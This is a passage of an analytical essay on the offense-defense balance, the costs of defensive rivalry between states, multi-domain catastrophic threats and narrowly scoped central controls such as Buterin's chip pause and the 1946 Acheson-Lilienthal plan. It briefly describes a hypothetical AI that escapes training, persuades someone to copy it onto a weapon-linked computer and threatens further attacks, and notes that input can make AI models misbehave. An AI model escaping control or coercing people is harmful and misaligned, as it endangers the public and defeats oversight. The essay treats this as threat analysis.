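If free countries become tyrannies at a rate (f) of 0.5 percent and tyrannies become free at a rate (e) of 2 percent, the long-run share of countries that are tyrannies is 20 percent. If strong defenses and controlled succession reduce e to 0.1 percent, the share rises to 83 percent. If e falls to zero, every country eventually becomes a tyranny. But strong defenses can also reduce f, because tyrants can no longer conquer free neighbors. If f falls to 0.05 percent while e is 0.1 percent, the share is 33 percent.

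Defense dominance therefore reduces tyranny in the long run only if it reduces f by a larger factor than it reduces e. How much it reduces f depends on where tyrannies come from. The Soviet army imposed communist rule on much of Eastern Europe, and better defenses might have prevented that. Lenin, Hitler and Mao took power from within their own countries, so border defenses were no help.

The formula also assumes that each country's fate is independent of the others, but Caplan thinks free countries affect tyrannies by making them look bad to their own officials. He discusses George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states divide the world. None offers its rivals' officials a better example, and their constant wars help each regime keep its supporters loyal. Caplan thinks such a world would be more stable than the twentieth century's mixture of free and totalitarian states. More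 countries would make it less stable, since any of them might liberalize and make the rest look bad.

Caplan still considers a single world state much more dangerous. He puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5 percent overall, 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and 25 percent if it falls to one. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present order does. Caplan replied that a world government would probably begin as a democracy anyway, and that if it later became totalitarian, there would be no free countries left outside it.

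This is a strong argument against putting everyone under one government, but the 0.1 percent figure makes pluralism look safer than it is because it covers only a tyranny over the whole world. If a hundred well-defended countries each became a permanent tyranny, the figure would not include them, although nobody in them would be free.

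## What does endless defensive competition cost?

Independent countries have to pay for their defenses even if none of them becomes a tyranny and they never go to war. Their soldiers and security engineers could have done other work, but a country with rivals becomes easier to attack if it stops paying for defense. If a pluralistic civilization lasts for millions of years, defense could use up a share of everything it ever produces. A supporter of central control can count that loss against pluralism even where defense has the advantage over offense.

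### How much rivals would spend

The simple formula p = A/(A + dD) gives an attack's chance of success once both sides have chosen their budgets. It can also show which budgets they would choose. Let V be the value of whatever they are fighting over. The attacker expects a profit of pV − A. The defender keeps the prize if the attack fails, so it expects (1 − p)V − D. Each side adds money until its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected gain. For the attacker, that happens when

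V × dD/(A + dD)² = 1

and for the defender, when

V × dA/(A + dD)² = 1

Both equations can hold only if A equals D, so the two sides spend the same amount even when technology favors one of them. Solving for that amount gives

A = D = dV/(1 + d)²

| Defender's advantage (d) | Each side spends | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.09V | 90% |
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% |
| 9 | 0.09V | 10% |
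| 99 | 0.01V | 1% |

Spending is highest when neither side has an advantage, because an extra dollar then changes the result most. It is equally low at d = 9 and d = 1/9, although the defender is fairly safe in the first case and will probably lose in the second. A small defense budget is therefore not evidence of safety, since it may mean either that a little defense is very effective or that more would hardly help.

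With n equal rivals, none of whom has an advantage, each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. The same reasoning gives a total of

V(n − 1)/n

Two rivals together use up half the prize, and ten use up nine tenths. Having many countries makes it less likely that all of them become tyrannies, but in this model it also makes their rivalry more wasteful.

These results come from the economics of conflict. Gordon Tullock introduced this kind of contest to study lobbying, Jack Hirshleifer applied similar models to war, and Stergios Skaperdas worked out which basic assumptions lead to the formula. In the model, rivals fight once over a single prize, care only about average gains, make no agreements and get no other benefit from what they spend. Each unit of effort costs as much as the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in this case the share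 of the prize that rivals spend doesn't depend on the prize's size. If effort instead becomes steadily more expensive, the share can grow with the prize, and rivals may together spend more than the prize is worth.

*Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) lets the outcome depend more or less strongly on arms. Total spending still rises with the number of rivals and the share of output they can fight over, and it falls if war would destroy much of that output. So the cost of rivalry depends heavily on how much a victor could take.

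### What countries spend now

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That was $352 per person, or 2.5 percent of world output. This share was the highest since 2009 (Arab News, *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze*, 2026).

This is far below nine tenths. If ten equal rivals followed the formula, total spending of 2.5 percent of world output would imply a prize worth only 2.8 percent. One explanation is that conquest gains little, since an invader can seize a mine more easily than the skills of a software company's staff. Another is that deterrence and alliances keep spending well below what the formula predicts. Either way, the nine-tenths figure is a warning about what could happen if victors could take everything.

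Military spending also varies widely around the average. Rivalry is fairly cheap while deterrence works but becomes extremely expensive if deterrence fails. Switzerland spends 0.8 percent of its output on its military and the United States 3.1 percent, while Russia spends an estimated 7.5 percent and Ukraine an estimated 40 percent. Ukraine's figure excludes much of the cost of its defense because SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor.

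A nuclear arms race is expensive, even though nuclear weapons are cheap for the damage they do. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put the cost of the American nuclear weapons program from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars, or roughly $100 billion a year. That total includes the expected cost of dismantling weapons and disposing of waste. The money may have been well spent if the weapons prevented a third world war, but both superpowers would have been better off if neither had needed them.

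### Why the middle may be worst

The simple contest assumes that the two sides fight. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe let them choose whether to fight. Two identical states receive the same income in every period. Each decides how much to spend on arms, sees what the other has spent, and then decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they divide the issues in dispute and the game continues. If they fight, the loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and never needs arms again.

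When defense has a large advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace costs little. As offense gets stronger, each state has to spend more to deter the other. Eventually deterrence costs more than they can afford, and they go to war. This fits the usual view that offense is bad for everyone.

Beyond that point, however, further increasing the offensive advantage can make the states better off, for two reasons. Once offense has the advantage, they spend less on arms as it grows, following the same curve as in the table above, because striking first matters more than having the larger army. (Very patient states are an exception, since they put everything they have into winning.) Wars also become shorter. The model's last version treats a war as a series of operations, any of which may end in stalemate. The average war lasts 1.1 operations if the attacker has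 a tenfold advantage, two if the sides are evenly matched, and 11 if the defender has a tenfold advantage.

The states' welfare is therefore U-shaped. It is highest when defense is very strong, lowest somewhere in the middle, and partly recovers when offense is very strong. In the middle, states need large armies to keep the peace, and they fight long wars with those armies if peace fails.

Harder attacks can require larger armies. In 1805 Napoleon attacked Austria with the 210,000 men he had available and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Russia's distances and poor farmland made it harder to attack, so in 1812 he first assembled 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or were captured. An armed peace can also become expensive. Germany's military spending rose from 1 percent of national output in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, and the historian Adam Tooze argues that its rearmament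 made war look like the logical next step.

The recovery under strong offense happens when one state conquers the other, so it offers pluralists little comfort. Japan's warlords fought for more than a century until siege cannons and permanent armies let three successive leaders unify the country. A long peace followed, but under a single government. The model also measures welfare by adding up the two states' resources, so the winner's gains can offset the loser's destruction, and it does not account for how the conqueror treats people. Even the savings on arms are uncertain. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the second of Japan's three unifiers, was left with a huge idle army and sent it to invade Korea, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands.

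Bressler and his coauthors prefer voluntary federation to conquest, and they warn that leaders often overestimate how quickly they can win. They also point out that oceans and mountain ranges favor defense. Their result supports a single state on an island that is easy to cross and hard to invade, such as Great Britain, but not a single state for the whole planet.

### When war could end civilization

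The U-shape depends on states being able to gain from winning a war. Bressler and his coauthors also consider a "Pyrrhic victory condition", under which war is so destructive that a state would prefer peace even if it were certain to win. No state then has a reason to attack, however strong offense is, and in the model no state needs arms. They think nuclear weapons may already have put much of the world in this position.

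A small chance of total ruin is enough to remove the case for unification by war. Suppose rivalry costs 10 percent of output forever, and a war would end the rivalry but might destroy civilization. Even if nothing else about the war mattered, it would be worth fighting only if the chance of destruction was below 10 percent. At today's military spending, the chance would have to be below 2.5 percent.

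But the prospect of ruin prevents war only if everyone who could start one understands the danger and wants to avoid it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* leaves out accidental nuclear war, harm to other countries, and the dangerous period when a country has nuclear weapons but could not yet retaliate after a first strike. It also leaves out actors like Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would welcome the destruction. With threats like these, stronger offense adds danger without bringing a quick victory that could offset it. The U-shape therefore applies to wars between states that can survive them, and not to a pathogen that anyone could release.

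### Would easy defense end the competition?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete, an account he considers better than offense-defense theory. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* similarly describes great power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialized states. If both works are right, the largest states could not relax even with a strong defensive advantage, and the spending would never end.

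Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favors military restraint, disagrees. It argues that great powers used to compete for one another's territory or for colonial resources, and that nuclear weapons and the poor returns from military adventures have changed this. But world military spending has grown for 11 years in a row, and China's for 31, which suggests otherwise.

Military spending fell in the early 1990s, according to Conversable Economist's *snapshots of global defense spending* (2026). This is a weak objection to Rosato, since spending fell after one of the two superpowers collapsed, not because defense had become easier.

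Even if great powers never stop competing, the offense-defense balance may affect whether they go to war, as Blagden (2021) argues in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*. It may also affect how much they spend on competing. In the simple contest, a rise in d from 1 to 99 cuts each side's spending from 25 percent of the prize to 1 percent, so the rivals still compete but spend an amount that a civilization could easily afford.

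### Ways to reduce the cost

In the simple contest, the two sides choose their budgets at the same time, but a defender can often build first and let the attacker see the result. If the defender has already spent V/d, even the attacker's first dollar would bring in no more than a dollar, so the attacker has no reason to spend anything. With d = 9, this defense costs 11 percent of the prize, compared with 9 percent in the simple contest, and it removes the remaining 10 percent chance of losing. It costs about 1 percent with d = 99, but as much as the prize with d = 1, so it works only for defenders with a real advantage.

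*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of AI and cyberattacks. A moderate amount of defense makes AI attacks unprofitable if defense is effective enough; otherwise, the two sides can settle into a costly arms race. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), which models an invasion that damages the disputed territory, suggests that penalizing aggressors just for taking part would also discourage them. In the simple contest with d = 9, the attacker's expected profit is only 1 percent of the prize, so sanctions worth more than that would make an attack unprofitable, provided the defender kept up its spending.

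Some defenses are also useful in peacetime. Clean indoor air prevents ordinary colds, and solar panels with batteries help during storms, so only part of their cost counts as a cost of rivalry.

Rivalry may make up for some of the resources it uses by spurring discovery. Bressler and his coauthors note that some historians credit conflict between city-states with contributing to the cultural achievements of ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy. Military programs also paid for early work on computers and the internet. It is hard to know how much of this people would have achieved anyway, and competition between companies or universities can spur discovery without armies. At technological maturity, little would remain to invent, so this benefit would mostly disappear, while defense could continue to use resources.

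If two evenly matched rivals agree by treaty to cut their spending by 90 percent, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning and saves 22.5 percent of the prize. But each is tempted to cheat. If one side keeps to the limit of 2.5 percent of the prize, the other does best by secretly spending about 13 percent, which raises its chance of winning to 84 percent. The savings therefore depend on inspection. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to scrap battleships and limit new ones. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936 because Japan had given notice that it would leave.

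A world authority could save much of the money that states now spend on arms, but it would have to pay for inspectors, police and enough force to put down rebellions. The world already spends two and a half times as much per person on its militaries as the $140 that Bostrom assumed for his High-tech Panopticon. However, watching individuals would not by itself persuade states to disband their armies.

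The larger cost could be slower progress. Suppose a world authority eliminated all military spending, at no cost, but reduced economic growth from 2 percent a year to 1.9 percent. After about 26 years, people would have less to spend than if they had kept the armies and the faster growth. This argument also weakens at maturity, when there may be little growth left to lose. Someone who expects a long mature period should worry more about the permanent cost of defense and less about economic stagnation, though the danger of a permanent tyranny would remain.

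### Competition among the stars

Space settlement could make the losses much larger. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star and send out new ships from each one. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights against ships traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Settlers differ in what they value, and each colony decides for itself. Eventually, the fastest travelers hold the frontier, regardless of what the first settlers wanted.

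An invented example shows why racing to settle new stars is wasteful. One group uses a tenth of each star system's resources to launch its next ships, which average 50 percent of the speed of light. Another group uses nine tenths and averages 51 percent. After 1,000 years the second group is ten light-years ahead and reaches every new star first, even though it has used up most of what it found. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences try to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations.

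This waste comes from racing to claim stars rather than from fighting, so a defensive advantage would not prevent it. It might even encourage the race, because a star is worth more if its first owner can keep it forever. Hanson's model leaves out coordination among colonies, which could change the result. His *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) says that what our descendants are like will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

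Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's argument on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagines a race between "Locusts", who care only about expanding, and "Eudaimonians", who want to create happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts by waiting to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. The instructions for creating those lives might slow their probes by one part in a trillion, which would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so tiny differences in speed would have limited time to add up. Error-correcting codes could also stop the probes' goals from drifting.

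Hanson agreed in the comments that this could work, but said it would take much foresight and self-control. Another commenter pointed out that it also assumes settlers can defend the stars they have claimed. If they can't, they may have to spend nearly everything on weapons. Defense dominance could therefore intensify the race while protecting those who want to stop racing and use what they have. *Space races* adds that long-range settlement would involve few generations, so selection would have less opportunity to change what settlers value.

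The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often treat as one. In an ordinary arms race, everyone would prefer to spend less, so an enforceable agreement could make everyone better off. The second problem arises when some values are themselves a competitive advantage. Locusts don't regard burning a galaxy for a little extra speed as a sacrifice, so nobody can offer them a better deal. In milder versions, people who refuse to lie, who stop to reflect, or who need to protect fragile human bodies may lose to rivals without these concerns.

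Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts could be very bad, though he doesn't assume it would be worthless, since the locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least against locust-like values. This prospect frightens him because the power to enforce those limits could also impose tyranny or stop society from changing.

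How much control this would take depends partly on whether defense has the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's argument put the probability that it does at about 80 percent, and guessed that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. If defenses are strong, other civilizations could keep the stars they reached and leave the locusts alone. Otherwise, they would have to stop anyone from creating locusts, and a ban that failed in a single star system could be enough for the locusts to spread.

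## Can safety in one domain make up for danger in another?

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that one offense-dominant domain need not doom a civilization, because defense-dominant domains can compensate. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had just raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai expected AI to produce rapid progress in many fields at once, and thought that a single field favoring attackers might then be enough to cause human extinction. Buterin replied that cannons favored attackers so strongly that castles stopped working, yet he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors offense more now than a thousand years ago.

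A commenter on the interview could not see how safety in one domain would make up for danger in another, because strong defenses against hackers don't seem to help against an engineered virus. The commenter also thought that physical warfare today is hugely offense-dominant if you count nuclear weapons.

Buterin's claim is plausible for defenses that serve the same goal. It fails when each domain gives attackers a separate way to end civilization.

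### Defenses that serve one goal

Castles and field armies both helped a ruler hold territory, so a stronger army could make up for weaker walls. In the simple formula for an attack's chance of success, their contributions add up:

p = A / (A + d₁D₁ + d₂D₂)

Here D₁ is spending on walls, D₂ is spending on the army, and d₁ and d₂ are how effective a dollar of each is relative to a dollar of attack. Suppose the attacker spends 100 and the ruler spends 50 on each defense. If d₁ is 3 and d₂ is 1, the attack succeeds one time in three. Cannons then reduce d₁ to 0.5, and the attacker's chance rises to 57 percent. If the ruler moves the whole budget to the army and better weapons raise d₂ to 2, the chance falls back to one in three, even though d₁ is still 0.5.

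Safety at sea can also help make up for danger on land. Buterin noted in the interview that Ukraine had cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy. This helped Ukraine keep exporting grain by sea, which helped pay for the war on land.

A commenter on Tabarrok's *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* argued that when rivals compete in several domains at once, a change in one domain usually shifts the overall balance by less than the change itself. Occasionally the shift is larger, because people reorganize everything else in response.

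### Separate ways to end civilization

If a failure in any one domain would be fatal, civilization survives only if it avoids failure in all of them. When the failures are independent, the chances of survival multiply:

S = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Suppose the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 for cyberattacks, 0.99 for physical attacks and 0.5 for biological attacks. The overall chance is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.49. Perfect protection against cyber and physical attacks would raise it only to 0.50. Raising the biological figure to 0.95 instead would bring the overall chance to 0.93.

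The numbers are invented, but the result hardly depends on whether the failures are independent. Whatever the correlation between them, the overall chance is between 0.48 and 0.50 before the improvement in biology and between 0.93 and 0.95 after it.

A version of Dai's worry also applies when no field is especially dangerous. If AI opened up twenty fields, each with a 99 percent chance of causing no catastrophe, multiplying those chances would give only an 82 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

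*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post about defending against hostile AI, calls a similar point the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, strong defenses elsewhere cannot save the defender. This is true almost by definition, and the difficult question is which domains are enough for a takeover. In the post's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Defenders could stop this plan by blocking any one of its steps.

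When an attack requires success in several domains, strong defense in one helps make up for weak defense in another. Suppose a terrorist has a 1 percent chance of hacking into a laboratory to make a virus and, if that works, a 50 percent chance of causing a pandemic with it. The whole plan has a 0.5 percent chance of success. A terrorist who already works in a suitable laboratory can skip the hacking and has a 50 percent chance. Cyber defense therefore helps against biological attacks that require hacking, but the commenter's objection still applies to the others.

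Layered defenses have the same limitation. Five layers that each stop half of all attacks let only 3 percent through if every attack has to pass all five, but attackers will look for a way around them. In a comment on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, Demski argued that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better way to kill people than any specific plan humans could think of. Defenses designed for known attacks are less reassuring against such an AI than against a terrorist.

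### How domains affect one another

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that large-scale biological defense against a hostile AI depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack and disable everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. If each condition has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 73 percent. A defense that works 95 percent of the time when all three hold, and never otherwise, would then work about 69 percent of the time.

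Cyberattacks can weaken medical care even when nobody intends to spread a disease. In May 2021, during the Covid pandemic, ransomware led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide, and hospitals canceled many appointments. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests that the owners or operators of equipment should be liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. He hopes this would encourage people to make computing and biological infrastructure more secure.

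An information attack could start a war over a disease that doesn't exist. One of the worst-case scenarios in a biosecurity publication from the Hoover Institution is a faked biological attack. A government could use the fake digital evidence to justify sanctions or military action. Vaccines and air filters would not help, but trusted laboratories in several countries could test samples and report that they had found no virus.

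Links between domains can also help defenders. Secure communications let people check that warnings from health officials are genuine. Buterin points out that much of biotechnology depends on sharing data, which people will do more willingly if they know that nobody can use it for another purpose. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, thousands of people help detect the virus by sharing readings from their air testers, and cryptography keeps the readings from revealing who they are.

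If hospitals, power companies and banks all relied on the same AI system for defense, a single trick might work against all of them. The security researcher ekr (2026) warns that an attacker who can send input to an AI model can make it misbehave, and that nobody knows how to eliminate this risk entirely.

### Comparing four kinds of threat

Three features of a threat are especially important for governance: how many people can carry out an attack, whether the harm spreads by itself, and whether defenders can recover. The table gives a rough comparison and lists nuclear weapons separately from other physical threats.

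| Threat | Who can attack? | Does harm spread by itself? | Can defenders recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Few people, but probably a growing number | Yes, if the pathogen is contagious | Slowly, perhaps after many deaths |
| Cyber | Many people | Sometimes, between machines with the same flaw | Usually, with backups and patches |
| Physical, without nuclear weapons | Many for sabotage, few for conquest | Rarely | Often, if the state survives |
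| Nuclear | A few states | Indirectly, through the climate and broken supply chains | Perhaps not after a large war |
| Information | Almost anyone | Yes, when people repeat it | Partly, because corrections arrive late |

**Number of attackers.** Biological attacks have been hard to carry out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use botulinum toxin and failed because it did not understand the bacterium. The research organization RAND (2024) concluded from experiments with several language models that they could not yet help plan a biological attack. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This suggests that the number of capable attackers is growing, although a chatbot's guidance does not supply the equipment or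 practical skill needed to cause a pandemic.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that drug companies already keep much of their data and many of their tools private, so open-source tools and data are a greater concern. Restricting them could slow medical research. One proposal would let legitimate scientists use the most dangerous data while keeping it from everyone else.

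A contagious virus can do far more damage than the attacker could do directly. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin gives a worst-case example of a disease that kills 45 percent of the people it infects, with each patient infecting 18 others. If this continued unchecked, the eighth round of infections would exceed the world's population. Buterin thinks clean indoor air could cut the 18 to nine or fewer. At nine, it would take until the eleventh round. Clean air would slow the spread, but people would need other measures as well to bring the number below one.

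Computer worms also copy themselves, but only to machines they can infect. Lies spread when people repeat them. Most physical weapons don't spread, so an attacker who wants to destroy ten times as many buildings usually needs about ten times as many bombs.

Wiblin suggested that computing might favor defense, or at least be neutral, because defenders can change a program as soon as they find a flaw in it. They cannot change the human body this way. Computer systems can also be rebuilt after an attack. In 2017 the NotPetya worm crippled the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt most of its network in about ten days. Maersk was partly lucky, because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of essential data offline.

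Buterin replied that people can put machines, such as AI advisers, between themselves and a threat. Air filters do the same for disease. He conceded that arbitrary new plagues are much harder to defend against than a modified form of Covid, which existing wastewater tests might detect.

RAND's 2024 report compares the cost of making a virus with the cost of protecting people from it. A university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while developing a complex vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. The world could still afford the vaccine despite this 10,000-to-1 ratio, because $1 billion is only about 12 cents per person. Time is a greater obstacle than money, because the virus can spread while scientists develop the vaccine and factories make enough of it.

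Corrections to false information have a similar delay. Buterin acknowledged complaints that, early in the war in Gaza, Community Notes appeared about a day after misleading posts, by which time most readers had already formed an opinion.

Recent assessments of biology are more pessimistic than those of computing or land warfare. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, an August 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, found that biology currently favors the attacker, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defense does. The even split suggests that it is too simple to say cyber favors offense, though counting arguments cannot settle the question.

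Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) summarizes "Easier to Start, Harder to Win", an essay by Shashank Joshi, the departing defense editor of The Economist. One of the essay's themes is that drones, satellites and other sensors have made land battlefields more transparent. An army that cannot hide has trouble gathering for a surprise attack. The US Army War College's War Room (2026) describes a growing belief that defense dominates the battlefield and makes stalemate inevitable, though its guests discuss how armies could advance again.

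Biology therefore has the most dangerous combination of features, because a fairly small group could start something that spreads by itself and kills people before defenders can respond. AI could increase or reduce this danger. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) note in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI can improve detection and crisis response, and can also help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons.

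### Does a whole civilization have a balance?

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, an essay from The Course Correct, combines the balances of different conflicts by taking their geometric mean. If one conflict favors defense by 3 to 1 and another favors offense by 50 to 1, the result is an offensive advantage of about 4 to 1. The essay offers this as only one possible method, and a serious flaw is that a large defensive advantage in one conflict can hide the danger in another. If the first conflict favored defense by 50 to 1, the mean would be even, although the second conflict would be just as dangerous as before.

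The essay also mentions weighting conflicts by the harm they would do, or checking whether any of them passes a danger threshold. A threshold is better when each conflict could be fatal, because it doesn't let safety in one offset danger in another.

A single offense-defense balance makes sense when an attacker has one goal, such as conquering a country, and the defender can move resources between ways of stopping it. It also works as a rough summary when one domain accounts for nearly all the danger. For a civilization facing many kinds of attack, the chance of surviving all of them over a stated period is a more useful measure. That chance depends on how many people want to attack as well as on technology. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe warned that shorthand claims about the balance between a hostile AI and humanity are probably "imprecise in many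 hidden ways".

People can still call a civilization defense-dominant if they mean that defense is strong enough in every domain that could destroy it. The defense conditional requires defense dominance in this sense, and one sufficiently dangerous domain is enough to rule it out. Evidence about secure software or stalemates on land therefore can't show that a civilization meets this condition, but evidence about biology alone could show that it doesn't.

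If threats in several domains could each be fatal, a civilization stays in danger until it has an adequate defense in every one. If software became secure in 2035 and clean air became universal in 2040, but protection against new pathogens took until 2060, civilization would remain vulnerable until 2060. Securing software five years earlier would not change that date unless it also sped up the work on pathogens.

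## Can central control be confined to the dangerous technologies?

If attackers have the advantage in biology but not in computing, a civilization might need central control only over biology. Domain-partitioned security puts offense-dominant technologies under central control and leaves the rest to many independent actors. The argument for it is that governance should differ between domains because the offense-defense balance does.

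Offense dominance shows where central control would be useful, but not whether control can be confined to those technologies. Someone has to draw a line between dangerous and ordinary activities and keep control from extending past it. A workable design must specify who decides what is dangerous, what the central body may see and stop, how it can reverse a decision, and who checks it.

### Narrow controls that Bostrom and Buterin accept

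Bostrom describes universal surveillance, but he also suggests narrower measures for biology. Governments could require background checks and monitoring of staff in some laboratories, and licenses for amateur genetic engineering. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Bostrom expects these measures to give only partial protection, against a limited set of dangerous inventions.

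Controls limited to dangerous technologies would work best in the first years after a dangerous discovery, when using it still takes special equipment and training. If only people in certain laboratories can make a new pathogen, screening job applicants there could noticeably reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare more lasting measures. Screening stops helping once the technique becomes easy.

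Buterin's exception is his emergency pause on AI hardware, which would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. A secure component in each new industrial chip would let the chip run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The bodies would not need to know what the chips were computing.

In *d/acc*, Buterin says he would target industrial hardware because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology. Cutting that power by a factor of ten to a hundred could therefore decide whether people win a fast struggle against a runaway AI. Leaving laptops alone would avoid putting kill switches in people's homes. He also thinks that having to go online every week for a signature would be annoying enough to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumers.

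The scheme would take years to become effective because chips already in use lack the component. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and old chips stayed in use, the three bodies could cut computing power by 90 percent only after 3.3 years and by 99 percent only after 6.6 years. The old chips would provide the remainder.

Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given AI to a third each year, the same AI would need about a tenth of the computing power after two years and about a hundredth after four. Governments would then have to extend the controls to laptops or let the controls lapse. Buterin wants to use the time before then to build defenses.

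### The plan of 1946

In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson published a much more detailed design, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main author.

The committee first tried to design an inspection system in which countries would run their own nuclear plants, promise not to build bombs, and let inspectors check the plants. It concluded unanimously that this would not work. Most steps toward a reactor are also steps toward a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. One type of uranium enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few capable people would want the job. Inspectors who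 did no research might not recognize a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The committee proposed changing what was illegal. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do the research on nuclear explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a violation and a warning, whatever its stated purpose.

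Countries and private groups would keep everything else, some of it under license. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate power with "denatured" fuel, which the committee thought was unsuitable for bombs without difficult processing. It estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

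Even so, the Authority would have owned about half of all nuclear power, because each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel.

| Question | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Buterin's hardware pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is dangerous? | A treaty settles the clear cases; the Authority, the United Nations or member countries settle the rest | Whoever defines an "industrial" AI chip |
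| What may the center see? | Mines, its own plants and licensed reactors; other sites if an international court finds good reason | Whether chips contain the component |
| What may it stop? | Anyone else's uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and work on nuclear explosives | All industrial AI chips at once, but no single user |
| How can it reverse a decision? | Move an activity across the line as knowledge changes | Resume the signatures |
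| Who checks it? | A United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council | Each body needs the other two to keep chips running |

The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Geologists also believed that rich deposits were rare. The committee recognized that its problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) similarly describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials, a description that fits few other dangerous technologies.

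Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and found that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. The American proposal to the United Nations still failed. According to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Bernard Baruch, who presented it, added sanctions that no country could veto. The United States would start destroying its own bombs only after the plan was in place. The Soviet Union, which was secretly working on a bomb, saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It proposed that everyone disarm first, but the United States refused because it could not have verified that others complied.

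Much of this quarrel was about who would be exposed during the changeover rather than where to draw the line between safe and dangerous activities. The committee had foreseen this difficulty, writing that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan, even though it would not affect whether the finished system worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that some researchers now want to revive the idea behind the plan for AI.

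### Why nuclear controls worked better than biological ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a weaker version of the Authority. By then, Summerscales explains, uranium had proved too abundant for anyone to control all the mines. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are still hard to make, so the agency concentrates on those. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it and film it.

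Measurements of plutonium at a large plant can be too imprecise to show whether enough for a bomb is missing. The agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, 80 kilograms, or enough for about ten bombs, could be missing without anyone knowing. This supports the 1946 committee's view that inspectors cannot make every kind of plant safe.

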